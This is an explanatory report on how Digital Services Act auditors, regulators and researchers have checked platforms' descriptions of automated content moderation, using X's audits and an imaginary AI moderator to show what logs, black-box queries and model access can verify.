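Under the Digital Services Act, auditors have judged content moderation mainly from documents, interviews and platforms' internal controls. In two consecutive audits of X, neither auditor reported testing moderation decisions to check whether the company enforced its rules fairly. Researchers and regulators have done more to expose errors in companies' descriptions of their own systems, usually by comparing those descriptions with a second record or testing the systems themselves.

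### Three rounds of audits

The first reports appeared in 2024 and covered 19 services. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, notes that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of those audits. The second round, in late 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds:

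| Year | Positive conclusions | Positive with comments | Negative conclusions | Services with a negative overall opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72% | 17% | 11% | 84% |
| 2025 | 79% | 15% | 6% | 83% (19 of 23) |

The first three percentages are shares of conclusions on individual obligations. Negative conclusions almost halved, but the overall opinions barely changed because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

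KPMG audits platforms, so it has an interest in how this record looks. The three shares it reports add up to 100% in each year, so they leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. An auditor's method can also affect the result as much as the platform's conduct does. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from being the only service with no negative conclusions in 2024 to having the highest share of them in 2025.

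For the duties that involve AI moderators, KPMG reports these results for 2025:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4): enforce rules diligently, objectively and proportionately | 74% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Article 15(1): publish transparency reports | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Article 17(1): give a statement of reasons | 62% | 19% | 5% | 14% |
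| Article 34(1): assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Article 35(1): reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Article 42(2): report staff and accuracy by language | 43% | 33% | 14% | 10% |

Auditors were strictest about omissions that are easy to see. Some transparency reports contained no accuracy or error rates for automated moderation, and some statements of reasons didn't mention automation. No platform failed on fair enforcement, which is much harder to check. According to KPMG, conclusions on that duty relied mostly on processes and controls that auditors had examined under other Articles. The imaginary platform could have a complaints process and weekly quality checks and still remove the nine-word post.

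Auditors treated systemic risks in a similar way. Albert reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that they mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but they did not say that the platform should have assessed any particular feature.

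KPMG found that no platform's controls over its recommender systems were mature enough for auditors to rely on alone, so auditors used substantive testing, by itself or combined with tests of controls. In 2025 auditors no longer reached negative conclusions, but many platforms still gave too little detail about how their systems weigh different factors. A description of an AI moderator that omits its thresholds has a similar weakness.

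The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, when Scott and Jahangir wrote that some of the year's documents had not yet appeared. FTI Consulting and Pornhub disagreed about whether the site protected minors well enough, and no description of the site could have settled that question.

The 2026 audits also have a wider scope, covering two codes of conduct, on hate speech and disinformation, for the platforms that signed them, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Five of the seven signatories of the hate-speech code included results for it in their 2025 reports. The first transparency reports on the common template were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Auditors in the third round can therefore compare a platform's figures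 with its competitors' more easily than earlier auditors could.

### Two auditors examine X

X had a different auditor in each of the first two rounds. FTI Consulting audited the year to August 2024 and published its findings in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). The accounting firm BDO covered the following ten months. They reached different conclusions on all three of the duties most relevant to a behavioral summary:

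| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1): explain moderation in the terms | Positive with comments: the terms did not explain algorithmic decisions or human review | Positive: the terms covered restrictions and linked to information on moderation |
| Article 14(4): enforce the rules fairly | Positive with comments: large and verified accounts could receive different treatment | Positive: X's rules included language and procedures supporting fair enforcement |
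| Article 15(1): publish transparency reports | Negative: no error rates, safeguards or reasons for complaints | Positive: the listed checks do not mention error rates or safeguards |

For Article 14(4), FTI used public information, written answers from X, internal documents and interviews with staff. It learned from the interviews and an internal policy that X made exemptions or escalated cases for some accounts, including those with more than 25,000 followers and those with gold or grey badges. FTI also found that X did little automatic detection of posts that broke its rules.

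This shows what interviews and internal documents can reveal, since someone who read only the general rule would expect X to treat every account alike. But FTI doesn't report how often large accounts kept posts that X would have removed from smaller ones. To find out, it could have compared decisions on similar posts from both groups.

FTI also reached a generous conclusion. It wrote that it could not thoroughly establish that X's enforcement was diligent and objective, but found with reasonable assurance that X complied, because X had a structured process and followed it. A process that permits unexplained exceptions doesn't seem to justify that level of assurance.

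BDO defined "diligent, objective, and proportionate" as "performed in accordance with X's policies". It then asked X about enforcement and read the company's rules and terms. BDO's report does not describe a sample of decisions or mention the special treatment of large accounts.

BDO used X's written policy as both the standard for enforcement and the main evidence that X had met that standard. If X had a discriminatory policy and applied it consistently, it would therefore meet BDO's definition. Reading a policy also can't show that a company follows it.

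The audits of transparency reporting differ in a similar way. FTI compared X's report with the list of required contents and found that parts were missing. X said it couldn't report the reasons for complaints because users typed them into an open text field. FTI suggested replacing the field with fixed options. It also watched a live demonstration of how employees compiled the figures by hand.

BDO quoted the full duty, including accuracy, error rates and safeguards, and then listed eleven audit steps. Two concern the general requirement to publish information about content moderation, and one of these mentions automated tools. None of the eleven mentions accuracy, the possible rate of error or safeguards. X may have added the missing information after FTI's audit, but BDO's procedures don't show whether it did. BDO's conclusion on Article 14(1) is also hard to interpret, because BDO rated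 X "Positive" but said that it "partially complied".

Two annual audits of X, by FTI and BDO, reached no conclusion on Article 16(6), which requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective way. FTI could not gather enough evidence for a conclusion, and BDO declined to give one because the European Commission was investigating.

On the imaginary platform, BDO's method would probably produce a positive conclusion, because employees would say that the moderator respects the exception for people who condemn slurs, and the policy would match their account. FTI's method might uncover special treatment that employees know about, but it would be unlikely to uncover the classifier's twenty-word pattern, because no employee knows about it and no document mentions it.

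### The evidence readers cannot see

In the public version of FTI's report on X, the lists of evidence for each obligation are blank. Readers can tell that FTI used internal documents and interviews, but not which documents it read. FTI says X withheld some information as commercially or legally privileged, which reduced the evidence available in some areas. FTI also cut back its testing of one duty on reporting illegal content because time was short and X had limited staff available.

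KPMG found that only some reports in the second round listed the testing method for every obligation. Researchers who studied the first round struggled to work out what evidence the auditors had used, according to Albert. If a report states only that the auditor "inspected" a description of an algorithm, readers can't tell whether the auditor checked the description against the algorithm's decisions or merely confirmed that the description existed.

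### Why auditors withhold conclusions

The most common reason auditors give for not reaching a conclusion is an open investigation. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised its members that they should often not conclude on an obligation while the Commission is investigating the platform over it. Albert reports that in the first round, auditors therefore gave no opinion on systemic risks for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

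The coalition argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. BDO makes the same argument about X. It withheld conclusions on ten provisions because it didn't have the documents, benchmarks or criteria behind the Commission's proceedings. BDO reached no negative conclusion on any obligation, but it still gave X a negative overall opinion, which it said would otherwise have been positive with comments. KPMG counts X among the 19 services with a negative opinion, so a service's inclusion in that count doesn't always mean that its auditor found a breach.

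Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. He reports that Holznagel doubts whether the law allows these disclaimers, and that the Commission had not formally addressed the question by December 2025.

The auditors are right that unseen evidence could change a conclusion, but that is true of every audit, and reasonable assurance doesn't require certainty. FTI reached conclusions on several duties that the Commission was already investigating, and it was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. An auditor can also submit test posts to a moderator without the Commission's files. At the least, the auditor could report the results and explain why they don't support a conclusion.

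The consequences can last for years if a case goes to appeal. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then hired BDO. Changing auditors is not improper, and some EU audit rules require it. In this case, though, FTI had reached negative conclusions and BDO reached none.

A second reason is that auditors do not see it as their job to interpret the law. In BDO's report, X is responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks". This keeps the auditor from inventing legal standards, but it can also let X define fair enforcement as following its own policies.

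Third, large accounting firms state in some reports that they give no assurance on the design or operation of algorithms, because such systems have inherent limits. BDO's list of limitations for X has no such exclusion, but it mentions rapid changes in digital services and measurement uncertainty.

The possibility of error is a reason to measure a classifier's performance. Auditors can't promise that it will never make a mistake, but they routinely deal with imperfect systems by sampling and setting a tolerance. A disclaimer this broad also changes what a positive conclusion means. If an auditor approves the imaginary platform's public explanation but gives no assurance on how its algorithms operate, readers shouldn't assume that anyone compared the explanation with what the algorithms do.

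Solarova and colleagues criticize the quality of the testing as well as its scope. They studied early reports on recommender systems and advertising, and found that the assessments of AI systems used inconsistent methods and had little technical depth. They propose simulating users and observing what the algorithms do.

### When the platform reports that nothing happened

For 14 provisions, BDO assessed only the design of X's processes, not how they worked in practice, because X had reported no relevant events during the audited period. One is Article 40(3), under which regulators can ask a platform to explain its algorithms. FTI had the same problem in its audit a year earlier. X had prepared a process for answering such requests, but neither audit could examine an actual explanation.

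The list also includes Article 23(1), which requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if a platform as large as X had no such users in ten months. X may have suspended them for breaking its own terms and not counted those suspensions under the Article. An auditor could check by sampling suspended accounts and looking at what they had posted. Instead, the auditor relied on X's account of events to decide which procedures to test.

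### Comparing one disclosure with another

Outsiders without access to platforms' systems can use the DSA Transparency Database to check the companies' transparency reports, because the totals in those reports should match the statements of reasons in the database.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analyzed 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, starting in September 2023. They compared the records with the platforms' transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies.

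Trujillo and colleagues later found contradictions about automation in data from the second half of 2025, which shows that the problem persisted through two rounds of audits. Some auditors may still have noticed it. KPMG reports that auditors found mismatches between platforms' internal data and their published reports, duplicate statements of reasons, and statements that never reached the database. Some platforms had controls on only part of the process for sending statements to the database.

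Both methods have limits. An outside researcher can see that two disclosures conflict, but usually can't tell which is wrong. An auditor can compare both disclosures with the internal data and find the cause. But if the platform's own system wrongly records automated decisions as human ones, the database and the report may agree and still be false. A behavioral summary based on those records would repeat the error.

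### An outside test of moderation services

Some companies sell automated moderation to websites and apps. A customer sends a text to the service and receives scores for categories such as hate speech. Outsiders can test these services with only a customer's access.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five content moderation services with about five million queries based on four datasets. All of them missed too much implicit hate speech, which conveys its message through coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged counter-speech, in which people argue against hatred, and slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. The services often relied on words for group identities, such as "black", when predicting hate speech. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

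The nine-word post is counter-speech, so the imaginary classifier's mistake closely resembles real ones. A vendor could truthfully say that its service detects hate speech and scores each text, but a customer would not learn from that description that the service also flags people who object to hate speech. The researchers found the problem by choosing texts that separated hate speech from objections to it.

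The test is limited as evidence about platforms because a platform may add its own thresholds, policy and human reviewers, which can correct some errors or create new ones. The vendor may also have updated the service since 2025. But the study shows that an auditor can find a pattern missing from a model's public description without seeing its code, given suitable posts, reliable labels and enough queries to distinguish the pattern from a few odd mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that vendors give customers better guidance on setting thresholds and disclose more about the limits of their services.

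### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City requires a simpler kind of algorithm audit under Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city.

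The main measure is the impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

The published summary therefore describes the tool's outcomes but not its rules. An applicant might learn that the tool selects fewer women, but not that it penalizes gaps in employment. A behavioral summary can state that rule without showing whom it affects. An auditor of an AI moderator would want to know both the rules and their outcomes.

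For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A missing report didn't prove that an employer was breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. Outsiders can't distinguish a violation from a case where the employer uses no automated tool, or has decided that a person has enough influence over each decision for the law not to apply.

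The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department also relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using.

The Digital Services Act avoids part of this problem. The Commission decides which services are very large platforms, so a platform can't escape the annual audit by judging that its moderator is outside the law. But it can still influence what the auditor examines, for example by reporting that no relevant events occurred or by describing a decision as made by a human. The New York case also shows the risk of using published audits to measure compliance, because a regulator who counted only the breaches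 found by the city department would have thought the law was working well.

### Who noticed when an account was wrong

Platforms' accounts held up best when they described something visible and easy to count. For example, FTI looked up X's terms and confirmed that X had published them in all 24 official EU languages, a check any user could have repeated.

Some claims failed when the auditor checked them. X told FTI that its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI tested it and found that it worked worldwide. This wasn't a breach, and X may not have known. But if a company can misdescribe a basic feature of its own website, its descriptions of more complex systems could also be wrong. According to Albert, X also said it had separately assessed the risks of its data practices but couldn't produce the document for FTI.

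Descriptions of how a moderator decides are harder to disprove. The person who knows most may be an engineer who isn't at the interview, or nobody may know. So far, the clearest evidence of hidden patterns in such systems has come from outside tests like the one by Hartmann and colleagues. Auditors have found missing figures and undocumented procedures, and regulators have found products or advertisements that a platform's checks let through. These groups look for different things, so when one finds no problems, an auditor learns little about what the others would find.

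An auditor's approval can also be wrong. In 2024, FTI found that X complied with the duty to maintain a public repository of advertisements and that the repository contained the required information, although searching it might be impractical. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including one over the same repository. According to KPMG's summary of the decision, the repository lacked essential data and had barriers to access.

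X raised the independent audit's conclusions during the case. The European Commission (2026) addressed them in its decision but still found a breach. If a platform defends its AI moderator by citing an auditor's approval of a behavioral summary, the Commission can likewise examine the moderator and reach its own conclusion.

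## What access and checks would let an auditor rely on a summary?

How far an auditor can rely on a behavioral summary depends on what the auditor can compare it with. Suppose the imaginary platform's summary contains six claims:

- The classifier removes every post that scores 0.90 or above.
- The language model applies the written policy to posts between the two thresholds.
- The moderator leaves up slurs that people quote to condemn them.
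- At least 95% of hate-speech removals are correct in every language.
- Engineers changed the system only once during the year, in June.
- An author's ethnicity has no influence on the decision.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing the available evidence against a specific claim, and notes that this evidence depends on the auditor's level of access.

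### What each level of access can verify

An auditor who has only the summary can look for contradictions but can't confirm any of the six claims. For example, if the platform's transparency report gives an accuracy of 70% for Estonian, either that figure or the summary's claim of 95% in every language is wrong.

Decision logs are much more useful. A good log records each post, its score, the system version, the decision and the time. The auditor can check whether the system removed every post that scored 0.90 or above, and whether the version number changed in any month except June. People can label a sample of removals in each language to estimate how many were correct. The log would also contain the nine-word post, so checking a sample of posts that quote slurs would probably show that the summary's claim about them is false.

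Logs only cover posts that people happened to write, so they may not show whether a post's length or punctuation led to its removal. An auditor with black-box access, who can submit posts and see the moderator's decisions, can write the missing posts and change one feature at a time. If the moderator receives account names, the auditor can also submit the same post under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds.

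A good test environment is a copy of the system that shows the classifier's scores and lets the auditor run each part separately, including the versions from before June. The auditor must first check that the copy makes the same decisions as the live system. The auditor could then send the nine-word post straight to the language model. If the language model leaves it up, the classifier is at fault, and the claim about the language model may still be true.

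The deepest access covers a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal states (the intermediate results it calculates for each post). To examine the claim about ethnicity, the auditor could train a small separate model to guess authors' ethnicity from the classifier's internal states. If the guesses are no better than chance, the classifier probably isn't using ethnicity. If they are good, the internal states contain information about ethnicity, but the classifier may not use it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar test for whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views.

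Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results. For example, the instructions given to the people who labeled the training posts might explain why the classifier treats every slur as hateful.

| Access | What the auditor can verify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | Whether the claims are testable and agree with other documents | Whether any claim is true |
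| Decision logs | Thresholds, dates of changes, and accuracy on real posts | Causes of decisions, and whether the logs are genuine |
| Black-box access | How a decision changes when the auditor changes the post | Which component decided, and rare failures |
| Test environment | What each component and version does | Whether the copy matches the live system |
| Weights and internal states | Whether a model holds certain information, and some unintended rules | Thresholds, human review and other parts outside the model |

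### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets auditors see only a system's inputs and outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and their choice can bias the result. Black-box tests can reveal failures, but a finite number of tests can't rule them out without further assumptions. If the imaginary classifier removed every post containing one obscure place name, an auditor could submit thousands of posts without noticing.

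Casper and colleagues warn that black-box methods for explaining decisions often fail to identify causes. An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently by calculating which changes to an input would move the model's score most. But methods for interpreting internal states are still imperfect, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis of large models remains difficult.

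Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more emphasis on the advantages of black-box access, which they consider the minimum for a meaningful audit. Two models can share the same training data, training procedure or architecture and still behave differently, so documents about any of these can't establish what the finished model does. Queries test the finished model directly, reveal fewer trade secrets, and let an auditor reuse the same test posts after the platform replaces its classifier.

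Black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice only if the platform answers the auditor's queries with the live system, so Cen and Alur are too confident when they write that this is guaranteed. They do acknowledge that black-box access is not always sufficient, since it can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

They also suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, with a presumption that one side has to disprove. Suppose a platform claims that its summary has 90% fidelity on removals, and the auditor finds 87% in a sample of 200. That result is too uncertain to refute the claim, so an auditor who presumed the summary was accurate would accept it. An auditor who presumed it was inaccurate would ask for more evidence. The second presumption fits reasonable assurance better, because the auditor needs positive grounds for confidence.

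Logs, queries and a good test environment should be enough to check most claims in a behavioral summary, because those claims concern what the moderator does. Access to the model's weights becomes important for claims about the model's reasons, or claims that it never uses a certain kind of information.

### What the law lets each party see

*Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators' access to the most advanced AI models depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to black-box queries. Platform auditors have stronger rights. Article 37(2) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give them all relevant data, let them onto the premises and answer their questions, and forbids platforms from hampering or unduly influencing the audit (reproduced in Prighter, *Article 37 Independent audit*).

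Article 5 of the European Commission's audit regulation also gives auditors access to IT systems, testing environments, staff and relevant subcontractors. Before the audit begins, the platform must hand over all current and past measurements related to its internal controls. If the imaginary platform re-examines 500 removals every week, the auditor should receive the results for the whole year.

Neither article mentions model weights. An auditor who wants them would have to argue that they are necessary for the audit. That would be easier for the claim about ethnicity than for the claim about thresholds. Auditors can't fine a platform that refuses access, but their contract must include a procedure for settling disputes.

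The Commission can do more. It may order a platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them, according to Prighter's *Article 72 Monitoring actions*. It may also require the platform to keep documents, and it may appoint outside experts and auditors to help. During an inspection under Article 69, officials and accompanying experts may demand explanations of algorithms and question key staff, according to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. According to *DSA Recital 96*, regulators may require data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of moderation algorithms.

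*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can get data under Article 40. They can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data, but this is of little use for studying removals because removed posts are no longer public. A national regulator can also vet them and request internal data on their behalf. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* lists the conditions for vetting, which include belonging to a research organization, being independent of commercial interests and disclosing the project's funding.

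The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the rules for vetted researchers, who may request data such as changelogs and archives of moderated content. These would let them check the claims about quoted slurs and the change in June. The regulator normally has 80 working days to decide on a request, so a researcher may not finish in time for that year's audit. But researchers must publish their results free of charge, and later auditors can use them.

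| Access | Auditor | Commission | Vetted researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logs | Yes, if necessary for the audit | Yes, by order | Yes, if necessary and proportionate for the research |
| Black-box access | Yes, through tests | Yes, by ordering access to algorithms | Not expressly mentioned |
| Test environment | Expressly included | Not expressly mentioned, but access to algorithms may cover it | Not expressly mentioned, but researchers may request some test results |
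| Weights and internal states | Not expressly mentioned; must be necessary for the audit | Probably covered by access to algorithms | Not expressly mentioned; would need a strong justification |

### Trade secrets, personal data and outside vendors

Trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse an auditor access. Under Article 37, auditors must keep what they learn confidential even after the audit, but this duty must not impair the audit. For vetted researchers, the European Commission says that commercial considerations do not justify automatic refusal, but they can justify a safer method of access, such as a secure environment that records who has viewed the data.

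Casper and colleagues describe several ways to protect a model while an auditor examines it. The company can provide an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the weights without letting the auditor copy them. The auditor can develop the analysis on a mock model first, then submit it to run on the real one. For full access, the auditor can work at the company's offices, much as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. Some combinations of an interface's outputs might still allow someone to reconstruct the weights, so the company needs a way to object to particular requests, and a third party should settle any dispute.

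The auditor's right of access expressly includes personal data. The auditor needs this data because judging a removal requires reading the post, and posts can reveal their authors' religion, politics or ethnicity. The platform could replace names with codes and show the posts only on secure computers. But if it removes every detail about the authors, the auditor can't compare groups.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that a company using another firm's model typically has its own logs and instructions, but not the model's weights or training data. If the imaginary platform rents its language model, it can't give an auditor the weights or training data. Article 5 still requires the platform to help the auditor when a contractor holds the information. The European Commission's examples include the guidance that outside moderators follow and the algorithms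 that vendors supply.

The platform bears this duty, so it should write audit rights into its contract with the vendor. The contract should also require notice of updates, since the vendor could otherwise change the moderator's behavior without the platform knowing. The platform could also submit the same 500 posts every week and investigate any change in the decisions.

### What SOC 2 and ISAE 3402 reports can teach

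Accountants already audit descriptions of complex systems. A company that stores its data with a cloud provider can't inspect every server, so it asks for a SOC 2 report, which follows a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and covers matters such as security and confidentiality. Another standard, ISAE 3402 from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers services that affect customers' financial reporting, such as payroll.

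In both type 1 and type 2 reports, the provider's management describes its system and formally asserts that the description is fair. The auditor checks that the description matches the system and omits nothing relevant. A type 1 report covers the description and the design of the controls on one date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months.

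Suppose a cloud provider states in its description that it cancels employees' access within 24 hours of their departure. The auditor gets a list of departures from the personnel department, selects 25 people, and compares their departure dates with the access records. If the provider was late in two cases, the auditor lists them in the report as exceptions, even if the overall opinion is favorable.

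Much of this would work for an AI moderator. The platform's managers could sign a dated behavioral summary and take responsibility for its omissions. The auditor could test the summary over the whole year and publish the exceptions beside it. Readers would know which statements the auditor had tested, how, and what the results were.

But SOC 2 and ISAE 3402 reports mainly cover controls. An auditor can test the claim that staff re-examine 500 removals a week the same way as the claim about departing employees. The claim that the moderator leaves up quoted slurs is a prediction about millions of varied posts, so the auditor needs an error rate and a much more careful sample.

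SOC 2 also has established criteria for what a system description should contain, while behavioral summaries have none. The new international standard ISO 42006 doesn't provide them because, according to Compact, it concerns audits of a company's AI management system and doesn't cover assurance of individual AI systems.

Behavioral summaries also need to treat outside vendors differently than SOC 2 descriptions do. A SOC 2 description may leave out a subcontractor's controls if it discloses the omission, and customers can then ask for the subcontractor's own report. A behavioral summary that left out a vendor's language model would omit part of how the moderation decision is made. The vendor's own report might show that its servers are secure, but not how its model handles slurs under this platform's policy.

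### Proposals for better audits

Solarova and colleagues propose audits with simulated users because accountants' usual techniques check a control at one moment, which works better for a ledger than for an algorithm that reacts to each user. Their worked example is about advertising to minors, but an auditor could use similar simulated users to test moderation on the live service.

An account that posts hateful text could harm real users, so the auditor might use private groups or post only text that condemns slurs. But the platform may treat private groups differently. Solarova and colleagues also cite research in which small choices, such as account settings or session length, changed the conclusions. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with several kinds of account.

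Sekwenz and colleagues propose sampling content separately for each systemic risk and having experts judge each post under the law and the platform's terms. On the imaginary platform, a sample taken before moderation would show how much hate speech users upload, and one taken afterward would show how much remains visible. Comparing the two would reveal failures that a sample of removals would miss, such as the hateful post that scored 0.55. The method is expensive because the experts need to know the language, the political context and the national law.

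*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) focuses on platforms' own records and proposes two steps. First, software would compare transparency reports with the public database of statements of reasons. Regulators or researchers would then obtain the moderated posts, have an AI system classify them, reconstruct what each statement should have contained, and review any mismatches.

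Comparing the summary with actual posts is the stronger check, but the AI system that makes the comparison could make the same mistakes as the moderator. If both treat a post condemning a slur as hate speech, the system will find no mismatch. People would have to label some of the posts independently.

Yearly audits may also be too slow. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring of AI systems after deployment. An auditor would set a limit, such as an error rate of 5% in each language, and keep estimating the risk that the system had exceeded it. This would suit AI moderators well if somebody kept labeling new posts. Without fresh labels, the auditor could detect a change in removal rates but couldn't tell whether the decisions had become worse.

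### A checklist for the imaginary moderator

The following checklist is a synthesis of the audit regulation, accountants' practice and the published proposals. No regulator has adopted it.

| Item | What the platform or auditor should record | How the auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and dates | The models, thresholds and instructions in use, with start and end dates | Compare them with the version numbers in the logs |
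| Scope | The content, languages and decisions that the summary covers | Look for removals that the description doesn't cover |
| Author and method | Who wrote the summary and from what sources; for extracted rules, the sample, the method and other rules that fit almost as well | Interview the writer and repeat the extraction |
| Sample | Removed posts and posts left up, from every version and the main languages | Draw the sample from complete records |
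| Results | Fidelity and accuracy by language and group, with margins of error | Recalculate them from the posts and labels |
| Known exceptions | Cases where the summary or the moderator often fails, such as short quotations of slurs | Test each exception and search for others with pairs of similar posts |
| Change log | Every retraining, new threshold, edited instruction and vendor update | Compare it with the logs and with decisions on a fixed set of posts |
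| Retesting | What the platform tested after each change, and the results | Repeat at least one test with new posts |

The sample is most important. Article 12 of the audit regulation requires it to be representative. The auditor must choose the sample size and sampling method without interference from the platform and justify both in the report. Where appropriate, the sample should also reflect changes in the service's context, such as an election.

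A platform employee may have to run the search that retrieves the posts. The auditor should write the search instructions, check the total against the platform's transparency report, and then choose the posts at random. If the search returns 380,000 hate-speech removals but the report gives 400,000, the auditor needs to find the missing 20,000 before drawing a sample.

Suppose the auditor completes the checklist in November and finds that the summary is accurate except for short posts that quote slurs. The platform could add this exception, and the auditor could test the revised summary on new posts. The revision would make the summary more reliable from then on, but it would not change what the platform had told its auditor and users earlier in the year. The platform would also still have to fix the moderator.

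### Cost and independence

Labeling would be expensive but not prohibitive. If the auditor sampled 1,000 removals in each of the EU's 24 official languages, and two people spent two minutes each on every post, the work would take 1,600 hours, or about a year for one full-time employee. Testing four versions of the moderator separately could take four times as long. That is a modest expense for a company like Meta, but a heavier burden for the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. The auditor can save money by running extracted rules automatically on all the logs and having people review only the cases where the rules or the consequences are uncertain.

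Some burdens are harder to reduce. An auditor may struggle to find two independent experts who read Maltese and know the country's law on hate speech. The platform also has to store removed posts securely and keep old versions of its models running. If the platform doesn't plan for this at the start of the year, the auditor may be unable to reconstruct what the moderator did before June.

Platforms pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. To limit this, Article 37 says the fee can't depend on the result, and a firm can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The firm also can't provide the platform with other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. The European Commission counts one-off tests of content moderation systems as such services, even when a platform orders them only for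 internal use. A consultancy that extracts rules from the moderator for the platform therefore can't audit those rules a few months later.

Under these rules, the auditor still has an interest in being hired again next year. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which auditors come to depend on the companies they examine, and complain that alternatives such as publicly funded auditing bodies have received little attention. Under current law, the Commission could appoint its own experts to draw a second sample from the same logs. If their results differed sharply from the auditor's, the Commission would know to investigate that summary and the auditor.
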